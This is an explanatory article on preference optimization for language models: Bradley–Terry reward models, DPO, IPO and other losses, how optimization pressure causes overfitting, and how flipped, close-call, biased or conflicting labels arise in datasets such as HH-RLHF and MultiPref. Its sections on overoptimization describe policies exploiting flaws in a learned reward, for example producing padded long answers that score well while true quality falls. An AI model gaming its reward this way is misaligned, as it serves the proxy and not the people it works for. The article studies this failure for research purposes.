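# Optimization speed and overfitting to noisy, finite preference data

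## Learning from comparisons and what optimizing faster means

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training that follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training shifts the model towards the kind of response they preferred. Developers like comparisons because picking the better of two answers is often easier than writing an excellent one. But a dataset of comparisons is finite, and some of its labels are wrong or contested. A model trained hard on such a dataset learns its errors and chance patterns along with the preferences behind it.

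Each preference pair in the dataset contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. Researchers treat the language model as a policy, which is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the model before preference training, and most methods limit how far the trained policy moves from it.

### From comparisons to rewards

Most of the theory starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt has a hidden numerical reward r(y), and that only the difference in reward decides how often people prefer one response to another:

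P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. With a reward gap of 0, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The better response is preferred 67% of the time at a gap of 0.7, 73% at a gap of 1, and 95% at a gap of 3. So at a gap of 1 the worse response wins 27% of the time, even if every label comes from exactly the process the formula describes. Adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can only reveal differences in reward.

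A reward model is a model that estimates r from the data. Developers usually take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They then fit it by maximum likelihood, that is, they look for the parameters under which the recorded labels are most probable. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, this amounts to minimizing the average over all n pairs of

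−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A pair contributes a loss of 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at a margin of 1, and only 0.05 at a margin of 3. A pair that the model ranks in the wrong order, with a margin of −3, contributes 3.05. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that this is ordinary binary classification with a logistic loss, so what statisticians know about that loss carries over. For example, the loss never reaches zero, and a wider margin always lowers it a little further.

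### Keeping the policy near its starting point

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to produce high-scoring responses. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, and so maximize

(average reward of the policy's responses) − β · K

Here K is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses that the trained policy π itself produces. It is zero if training has changed nothing. Sampling 16 responses and keeping the one with the highest score moves the policy by about 1.8 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 moves it by about 10. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty per nat. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

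The classical way to maximize this objective is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

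π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of an online course on post-training, works through the algebra. The objective turns out to equal β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum lies at π = π_opt.

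Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, and nobody can compute it for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z cancels. What remains is the implied margin,

m = β [ log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ]

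and the DPO loss is the average of −log σ(m) over the dataset. It is the reward model's loss again, with the policy's own log-probabilities standing in for the scores.

A smaller β means that the model must change more to reach the same margin. Suppose fitting the data requires a margin of 1. With β at 0.1, the difference in brackets must reach 10, so the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one must grow by a factor of about 22,000. Spread over an answer of 200 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), this is a change of 0.05 in log-probability per token. With β at 0.01, the same margin requires a difference of 100. The loss constrains only the margin. As Lambert notes, the probability of the preferred response can fall during training, provided that the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

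DPO appeared in May 2023 and took some months to catch on. According to the RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, users first had to find the right data and settings, in particular "surprisingly low learning rates". How strongly to optimize was therefore a practical problem from the start.

### Two meanings of "faster"

Developers who want to optimize faster can fit their existing dataset more aggressively by raising the learning rate (the size of each update), passing over the data more often, or lowering β. Or they can look for an algorithm that needs fewer steps or fewer comparisons to reach a given quality. Fitting fixed data more aggressively risks overfitting, meaning that the model fits accidents of the training labels that do not hold for new pairs. A more efficient algorithm may or may not carry that risk, depending on what makes it efficient.

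The settings that control optimization pressure strongly affect how good the trained model is. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, over a grid of learning rates and values of β. At 4 billion parameters, the best settings produced a model 295 Elo points above the worst, which corresponds to winning about 84% of direct comparisons. The worst settings left the model below the checkpoint it started from. Settings that apply too little pressure leave a model roughly where it was, so this drop means that training did damage.

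The damage can be obvious from a model's answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the 2025 paper that introduced the Community Alignment dataset, reports that after DPO with β at 0.05, a 70-billion-parameter model began counting (1, 2, 3 and so on) or repeating itself at the end of its answers. The researchers had to raise β to 0.2 for that run.

The effect of extra passes over the data is less predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained a reward model for four passes instead of one and saw no change in the quality of the responses it selected, whereas one pass over four times as much data helped substantially.

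Lowering β moves the optimum further from the reference policy, but it also shrinks the training steps towards that optimum, because β multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the effect on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. At β = 0.01 the policy ended 0.54 nats per token from the reference. At 0.002 it moved further, to 0.83, but at 0.0005 it barely moved. Optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each step, offset much of this shrinkage until β becomes very small. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern on a paraphrase-detection task, where a larger β made updates too aggressive and a smaller one weakened the signal, though the differences in accuracy were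 modest.

The claim that a smaller β means stronger optimization therefore describes where training would end if it ran to completion. For a run of limited length, the KL divergence the policy actually reaches is a better measure of optimization pressure than the β setting. KL divergence is only a useful measure within one method, though, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more of it than best-of-n sampling for the same gain.

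An optimizer that minimizes the same loss on the same data in half the steps will also reach an overfitted policy in half the steps, unless someone stops it sooner. Efficiency can also come from better data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that works in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates new pairs of responses, an annotator labels them, and DPO trains on the new batch. In the paper's mathematical model, with large enough batches, the error shrinks by a constant factor every round. A learner limited to comparisons from the original policy needs, in the worst case, about four times as many comparisons for each halving of its error. The extra speed of the first method comes from new information, so it need not cause overfitting. It can still go wrong in practice, and the paper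 cites earlier findings that repeated training on the judgments of one AI annotator leads to overfitting or degenerate behaviour.

### Overfitting and overoptimization

Overfitting and overoptimization are different failures, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) distinguishes them. A reward model overfits when its loss on held-out comparisons starts to rise, which researchers had observed after a single pass over the data. A policy overoptimizes when its true quality falls while its score under the learned reward keeps rising.

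Measuring overoptimization requires some measure of true quality, which is expensive when the judges are human. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models. During optimization, the large model's score for the policy's responses rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

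A reward model that does not overfit in the usual sense can still cause this. Suppose that longer answers usually win in the training data. A reward model that has learned to favour length will then do well on held-out pairs, since they come from the same source. But the policy can produce padded answers much longer than any the annotators saw, and the reward model will score those highly too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the "generalization gap" in this case as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the training distribution and on the optimized policy's responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call overoptimization "distinct from the classical concept of overfitting" because it concerns responses that the dataset does not cover, so there is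 no direct evidence about what choosing them would lead to.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Under weak regularization, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data and then declined. The decline began before any pair was repeated, so repetition cannot explain it.

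Held-out comparisons don't reliably detect this kind of failure. For each Qwen3 size, Mahadik and colleagues picked the setting with the lowest validation loss and tested the resulting model in chat evaluations. On a scale from 0 for the best available setting to 1 for the worst, the chosen settings averaged 0.62, and the one chosen for the smallest model was the worst available. This is partly because β enters the DPO loss itself, which makes losses at different values of β hard to compare, but rankings at a fixed β were also unreliable.

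### Three sources of error

Some labels are wrong. For example, a rater might skim two long answers, miss a calculation error in one and mark that answer as better. The flip rate ε is the probability that a recorded label reverses the correct one. Not all such mistakes are random. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) argues that the Bradley–Terry assumption often fails in practice because annotators can be inconsistent or biased.

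Other labels conflict even though nobody has made a mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of one reader who wants a concise answer and another who wants a complete one, so they choose different responses. A single reward per response cannot represent both preferences, and the fitted value falls somewhere in between.

The last source is sampling error, which comes from having too few comparisons, even if every label is drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. Zhu and colleagues give a minimal example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the best response with one of the others a thousand times and with the remaining one only once. That single comparison favours the better response with probability 0.73, so there is a 27% chance that all the evidence about the pair favours the worse one.

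Collecting more data of the same kind reduces only sampling error. If the true reward gap is 1 and 10% of labels are flipped, annotators will record a preference for the better response about 68% of the time instead of 73%, and a reward model trained on unlimited data will learn a gap of about 0.78. When annotators' tastes conflict, more labels give a more precise estimate of how the population splits but don't resolve the disagreement. A developer often cannot tell from the dataset which case applies, since a 60–40 division of labels could come from careless raters, two camps with firm views, or two responses of nearly equal quality.

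### How much optimization a dataset can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move from its reference, given n comparisons of a certain quality. In their model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log n or of K, whichever is smaller. Once K passes about log n, moving further adds no gain and risks overoptimization. More data helps slowly because its effect is logarithmic. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises log n by half and the achievable gain by about 22%.

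Their ceiling applies to any method of using the comparisons, so it describes a limit in the data. Huang and colleagues argue that the overoptimization people see in practice comes instead from algorithms that use the data inefficiently. They blame the KL penalty in particular, which they consider too weak to keep a policy away from responses that the data barely cover.

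## Where wrong and conflicting labels come from

How much a policy can learn from a dataset depends on the quality of the comparisons as well as their number. A label can mislead because it was flipped by accident, the two responses were close in quality, raters share a bias, or raters want different things.

### Four processes and their formulas

The simplest kind of error is a random flip, as when a rater clicks the wrong button. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, assume that every pair has the same flip rate ε. If correct labels favour y₁ with probability p, the recorded labels favour it with probability

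(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Flips therefore pull every probability towards one half. With ε at 10%, a response that every rater prefers wins only 90% of its recorded comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2 under the Bradley–Terry model. As long as ε is below 50%, the better response still wins more often than it loses, so enough labels will show which response is better. Recovering the original gap also requires an estimate of ε, which some of the corrected losses described later use.

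In a close call, nobody has slipped. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, give an example from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. A user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. The label for such a pair is close to a coin toss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks the response with the lower reward with probability

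σ(−|r(y₁) − r(y₂)|)

which rises to 50% as the gap shrinks to zero. More labels do average this out, but the cost depends on the gap. At a gap of 1, a majority vote of about 10 raters finds the better response 95% of the time. If 10% of labels are also flipped, it takes about 17 raters. At a gap of 0.1 and with no flips, it takes about 1,100. Most datasets have one label per pair, so a reward model has to pool the evidence from similar pairs instead.

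Raters can also share a bias. A rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, cite earlier work showing that raters as a group lean towards longer responses. No single formula covers every bias, but a simple one adds a bonus b(y) for the irrelevant feature:

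P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂) + b(y₁) − b(y₂))

Suppose the short answer's quality r is higher by 0.5, but raters add a bonus b of 1 to the long answer for its length. They will then choose the long answer 62% of the time. Collecting a hundred times as many labels would only give a more precise estimate of that 62%, and a reward model fitted to them would learn r + b.

Finally, people may want different things and go on wanting them. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give each type of user u a separate reward function, so that

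P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = average over u of σ(r(y₁; u) − r(y₂; u))

Even if each person follows a Bradley–Terry model, the population as a whole generally does not. If half of users prefer y₁ by a reward gap of 3 and the other half prefer y₂ by the same gap, y₁ wins 50% of the time. It would also win 50% of the time if everyone thought the two responses equally good, so we can't distinguish the two cases by collecting more anonymous labels.

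### Why an agreement rate is not an error rate

Preference data has no reference answers to check labels against, so researchers often measure how well raters agree. Liang and colleagues measured agreement on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. People judged 200 pairs, and two language models, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-Max, judged 1,000 pairs that included those 200. Agreement among the people, the models and the dataset's own labels ranged from 57% to 76%. Liang and colleagues infer that roughly 25% to 45% of labels are noise.

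Subtracting agreement from 100% gives an error rate only if one of the two raters is always right. Suppose instead that both make mistakes independently at the same rate e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 76% then implies an error rate of 14%, and agreement of 57% implies 31%. Other assumptions give different answers. Two raters who both favour longer answers will wrongly agree on every pair in which the longer answer is just padded. Two careful raters who follow the same Bradley–Terry model will agree on only 61% of pairs with a reward gap of 1, even though neither has made a mistake.

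Percentages also overstate how reliably raters agree, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, therefore recommend measures that correct for chance. One of these, Cohen's kappa, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, the range in Liang and colleagues' data becomes 0.14 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement.

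Comparing raters' labels with experts' labels comes closer to measuring error, if the experts are right. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), human raters agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and a group of AI raters agreed with them about 64%.

### A quarter of HH-RLHF

Two estimates put the share of suspect labels in HH-RLHF at about 25%, but they measure different things. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset, shuffling the examples each time, and averaged the models' margins for every pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models, on average, scored the response the rater had rejected higher. As a check, they had GPT-4 relabel a held-out set. Its labels matched 16% of the originals among the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54% where margins were near zero, and 96% among the 500 pairs with the highest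 margins.

A very negative margin is thus a good sign that GPT-4 would reject the label. But the 25% also includes pairs with slightly negative margins, many of which are probably close calls. The models also learned from the same labels they were used to check. If most raters favoured longer answers, the models would learn to do the same, and a correct label for a short answer could then look like a mistake.

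*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared raters' labels with those of eight outside reward models that scored well on RewardBench, a benchmark for them. None of the eight matched the rater's choice for 7.1% of the labels, and only one to three did for another 18.7%, which together give the paper's figure of "over 25%". In one pair where none matched, a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas. The rater preferred a response suggesting that the user talk to the dog and find out what it needs over one suggesting a dog bed and toys.

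Three annotators then relabelled 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement. This sample overrepresents the most disputed pairs, so its proportions don't represent the whole dataset. Where no reward model had agreed with the label, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases they examined to mislabelling. If that share held for all such pairs, which make up 7.1% of the dataset, the mislabelled ones would amount to about 4.5% of the dataset. The other groups probably contain mistakes too, but many of their labels are disputed for other reasons. Where the three annotators disagreed among themselves, mislabelling explained only 2% of cases. Most of the rest involved subjective questions, different criteria, or different ideas of how good an answer has to be.

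Some papers use "unreliable" even more broadly. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) describes a dataset as a mixture of reliable and unreliable pairs, and counts a pair as unreliable if its prompt or responses are poor, even if the label is right. The share of pairs that are unreliable in this sense can't be used as ε in a formula about flipped labels.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

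Datasets with several raters per pair show disagreement directly. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. Zhang and colleagues found that raters diverged on 39% of them, after setting aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and they diverged on 24% of about 12,000 pairs. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

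We can't infer a cause from these rates either. Under the Bradley–Terry model, four raters with identical tastes would split on 18% of pairs by chance, even at a reward gap of 3. So Zhang and colleagues read contested pairs and coded why raters might have differed, allowing several causes for each. They coded verbosity as a cause in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In one pair, about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other had 53. They coded errors in the responses as a cause in only 14% and 24%. They attribute most disagreement to individual taste and ambiguous prompts. However, they sampled only 50 pairs per dataset, and the coders agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of about 0.6).

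Other researchers treat disagreement mainly as noise. Wang and colleagues assume that raters' choices are noisy measurements of an underlying truth. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each rater is and infers a hidden correct label from the conflicting ones.

The strongest practical argument for this side is that cleaning the data works. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) started from 40 million preference pairs. People verified a small set under a strict protocol, language models extended the checking to the rest, and 26 million pairs remained. The best reward model trained on them, with 8 billion parameters and the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. But when a benchmark has one correct answer per pair, a model loses no points for ignoring legitimate disagreement. One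 of the 8-billion-parameter models scored 93.7% on RewardBench, where wrong labels were removed by hand, but 70.6% on a benchmark of real human preferences. The lower score still beat earlier open models, but differences in taste could account for many of the remaining errors.

Kraus and Kroll argue that whether disagreement between raters is an error depends on the task. If raters count how often a name appears in a document, any disagreement is a mistake. Deciding whether a passage is sexist requires them to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so some disagreement is legitimate, though some labels will still reflect fatigue or unclear instructions. In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) also argue on moral grounds that developers should preserve legitimate variation because it represents people's differing values, whether or not it improves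 a model. They accept that separating this variation from error is difficult in practice.

The way researchers ask the question can also create a conflict that raters don't feel. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses instead of picking one. For 79% of 107 prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three assigned raters, which picking a single winner would have hidden. The figure is weaker evidence for distinct cultural viewpoints, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and raters accepting at random at that rate would produce the same pattern for about 80% of prompts. Evidence for distinct viewpoints therefore has to come from the participants' written reasons.

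Some labels may express no preference at all. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, then gave nearly unrelated answers when asked again months later. The paper distinguishes these "non-attitudes" from genuine preferences, preferences people construct on the spot, and artifacts of how the question was asked. It proposes repeating questions, rewording them and changing their order to see which answers stay the same.

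If empty answers were coin tosses, they would fit the flip formula, and a share q of them would have the same effect as a flip rate of q/2. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency had a direction, which means the errors don't average out. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters also changes whose views remain, however, so the shift doesn't prove that their ratings were empty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

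### Soft labels and rewards with a variance

A developer with several votes per pair can keep the split instead of recording only the winner. The soft label c is the share of raters who preferred y₁, and the loss for a reward gap m = r(y₁) − r(y₂) becomes

−c log σ(m) − (1 − c) log(1 − σ(m))

The loss is lowest when the reward gap m equals log(c/(1 − c)), where c is the share of votes for the first response. Three votes out of four give a gap of 1.1, and two out of four give 0. The Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap, so it can't distinguish a pair that sharply divides raters from one they don't care about. In practice the gap may not shrink enough. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every individual vote and found that the models still gave many contested pairs about as large a gap as pairs raters agreed on.

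Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, instead give each response a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s. Then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s can now represent a response that some people love and others dislike. However, doubling every μ and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't fix the scale of either.

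The paper's remedy is to add two yes-or-no labels for individual responses, one for whether the response clears a low quality threshold and one for whether it clears a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 50% chance of clearing the second. The mean must then be 1, and since 84% puts the low threshold one standard deviation below the mean, s must also be 1. Adding these labels improved reward models and the policies trained on them on four datasets, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. However, the labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so their mistakes about quality can affect the estimated variance.

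### When user types differ

Soft labels preserve how many people chose each response, but not how much each person cared. Shirali and colleagues show why this matters when a single policy must serve everyone. They aim for the policy that maximizes average reward across user types, minus the usual KL penalty. They acknowledge that giving everyone equal weight is a social choice.

DPO does not find this policy, even with unlimited data. It ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random user prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset. In one of the paper's examples, three equally common types of user rate summaries as follows.

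| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks it first because it wins 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative. In each comparison, two types slightly prefer it and only one strongly objects. Anonymous labels can't correct this, since a uniform population with a very slight preference for medium summaries would produce the same 50.3%. The Borda ranking also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. Using rewards estimated from 1,519 survey questions, Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking for 20% of the questions.

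Suppose now that one user of each type labels every pair. A method that reaches the right policy as data grows is called consistent, and Shirali and colleagues construct one by training only on pairs where all the types agree. It works because σ(z)/σ(−z) equals e^z. Multiplying this ratio across k types shows that, when all of them agree, they choose y₁ with probability

σ(sum of the k reward gaps) = σ(k × average gap)

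Multiplying the margin in the DPO loss by k therefore recovers the average. In the summary example, long beats medium by an average of 1/3, so it wins 73% of the unanimous votes. But the three types agree on only 9.4% of such comparisons, and the loss discards the rest.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a consistent loss must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The proof covers losses that, like DPO's, depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the policy and reference policy give them. A developer who trains the policy directly with such a loss therefore has to give up either consistency or those pairs.

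In a test with three artificial user types on HH-RLHF prompts, the policy trained on unanimous labels ranked responses in line with the average reward 71.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. The researchers redrew the votes for each pair until all three types agreed, so this comparison doesn't include the effect of discarding data. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and relabel the dataset using their average score. This uses all the labels and is still consistent, but the developer has to know each rater's type and pay for every extra model.

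## Why a few hard labels push fitted rewards to extremes

A hard label records which response was preferred but not how strongly. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such labels by maximum likelihood can produce rewards far more extreme than the underlying preferences.

Suppose 60% of careful raters would prefer y₁ to y₂, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. If only one of them labels the pair, the observed win rate is either 100% or 0%. The loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as the margin m grows, so the best-fitting margin is infinite, and in 40% of cases it favours the worse response.

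Adding a few raters helps less than one might expect. If each rater independently picks the better response 60% of the time, three raters are unanimous with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28%, and the fitted margin is infinite. In almost a quarter of those cases, they agree on the worse response. It takes seven raters to bring the chance of unanimity below 5%. Averaging the votes into a soft label, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) suggests, gives a finite margin only if the raters disagree. A two-to-one vote, for example, gives a margin of 0.69.

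The same thing happens across a whole dataset if the model can rank every training pair as labeled. Doubling all the margins then always lowers the loss on every pair, so there is no finite optimum. Two opposite labels for the same pair would prevent this, but a dataset with one label per pair has few such conflicts.

### What the gradient does during training

The slope of the logistic loss with respect to the margin is

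d/dm [−log σ(m)] = −σ(−m)

so each step of gradient descent pushes the margin up with a force of σ(−m). The force is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. If training could adjust one pair's margin directly, in small steps starting from 0, the margin would follow

m + e^m = 1 + t

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The margin reaches 3 at t = 22, 5 at t = 152 and 10 only at about t = 22,000. No run ever arrives at the infinite optimum. How far it gets depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which is why optimization pressure matters so much under this loss.

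A wrong label exerts more force than a correct one once the model has learned to favour the better response. If the model favours that response by a margin of 3, a correctly labelled pair exerts a force of 0.05. A flipped pair has a margin of −3 and exerts a force of 0.95, about 20 times as much. If 10% of the labels in a dataset are flipped, those pairs account for 10% of the total force at the start of training and 69% once the model favours the better response by 3 in every pair.

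This strong pull is useful when many labels bear on the same question. If the true gap is 3 and annotators make no mistakes, 95% of labels favor the better response. The many weak pulls from those labels exactly balance the few strong pulls from the other 5%, so the margin stays at 3. But a model with enough capacity to treat each pair separately can satisfy a wrong label by memorizing that pair, and late in training most of the gradient pushes it to do so.

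### Why DPO can ignore its KL penalty

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced what an infinite margin does to the policy. Under the KL-penalized objective, the best policy satisfies

π(y_l)/π(y_w) = [π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)] · exp(−m/β)

If the fitted reward gap m is infinite, the policy never produces the losing response, however large the penalty strength β is. This can happen when a true preference of 80% looks like 100% in a small sample. It also happens when a response loses its only comparison, and in a large space of possible responses many will appear only once.

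This effect appeared in a toy experiment with three responses, a, b and c. The dataset compared each pair once, with a beating b and c, and b beating c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on a at every β tested.

The argument describes the optimum, and a larger β slows the approach to it. Let h be the log-ratio difference in the DPO loss, so that m = βh. In the one-pair calculation above, h reaches 46 nats by t = 10,000 when β is 0.1 and 9 nats when β is 1. But h grows without limit whatever the value of β.

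Azar and colleagues also explain that a separate reward model might be safer because, in practice, it underfits. If its training ends with a reward gap of 3 between two responses instead of an infinite gap, a policy trained against it with β at 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by only about 20. DPO skips the reward model and so loses this accidental protection.

More recent theory has not fully solved the problem. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) derives finite-sample guarantees for a pessimistic form of DPO, but it assumes that all the log-ratios are finite and that the loss attains its minimum, so the guarantees don't cover the infinite case. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that, for a single pair, adding a KL term estimated on the dataset's own responses gives a finite optimum, though the proof adjusts the two probability ratios directly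 instead of training a model's parameters.

### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues trace the fault to the quantity that DPO in effect maximizes, the log odds of winning, which has no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the log odds as raising it from 50% to 91%. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability of winning itself, minus the usual KL penalty. For a dataset of hard labels this leads to the loss

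(h − 1/(2β))²

The target comes from counting each comparison in both orders. The label is 1 and the target for h is 1/β when the winner is listed first, and both are 0 when the loser is listed first. The best compromise is halfway between the two targets, at 1/(2β).

With β at 0.1, h should therefore reach 5, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 148. With β at 1, the factor is 1.6. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and one of them always wins, IPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 62% with β at 1 and 99% with β at 0.1. DPO's optimum gives it 100% in both cases.

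IPO limits the error from a small sample but doesn't remove it. If many raters labelled a pair and 60% preferred the same response, the average target would be 0.1/β in that response's favor. With a single label, the target is either 0.5/β or −0.5/β, which is five times too large in magnitude and has the wrong sign 40% of the time.

### How other losses treat fitted and misfitted pairs

Tang and colleagues write the loss as f(m) and show that any standard loss for binary classification, including the logistic and squared losses, can serve as f. The table below gives the force each loss exerts on a pair, −f′(m), divided by its force at a margin of 0. A negative number means the loss pushes the margin back down.

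| Loss | f(m) | Force at m = 3 | Force at m = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.09 | 1.9 |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | −2 | 4 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 1 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 0.05 | 20 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | 0 | 4 |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^m)² | 0.02 | 0.3 |

SLiC also trains directly on preference pairs. The squared loss has a target margin of 1 here and ½ in Azar and colleagues' version, a difference equivalent to a factor of two in β.

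On pairs the model already fits, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep pushing the margin up, though more and more weakly. Tang and colleagues found that, with β set to 1, all three losses drove the policy to the single winning response in Azar and colleagues' three-response problem. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop pushing once the margin reaches 1, and the squared loss pulls the margin back down if it goes above 1.

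The losses rank differently on pairs the model badly misfits. The exponential loss is by far the worst because the force from a flipped label grows exponentially. The squared loss behaves well on fitted pairs, but on misfit pairs its force grows in proportion to the misfit. IPO therefore protects against infinite margins but gives more influence than DPO does to a label the model confidently contradicts. The logistic force levels off at twice its starting value, and the hinge force is constant. Only the Savage loss, which isn't convex, has a force that falls toward zero on extreme misfits.

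A mislabelled pair can still do harm even if the force it exerts in training levels off. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) calculates how much such a pair shifts the trained policy, and proves that DPO is not robust by this measure. Among the methods it compares, only its own, Hölder-DPO, shrinks this shift toward zero as the misfit becomes extreme.

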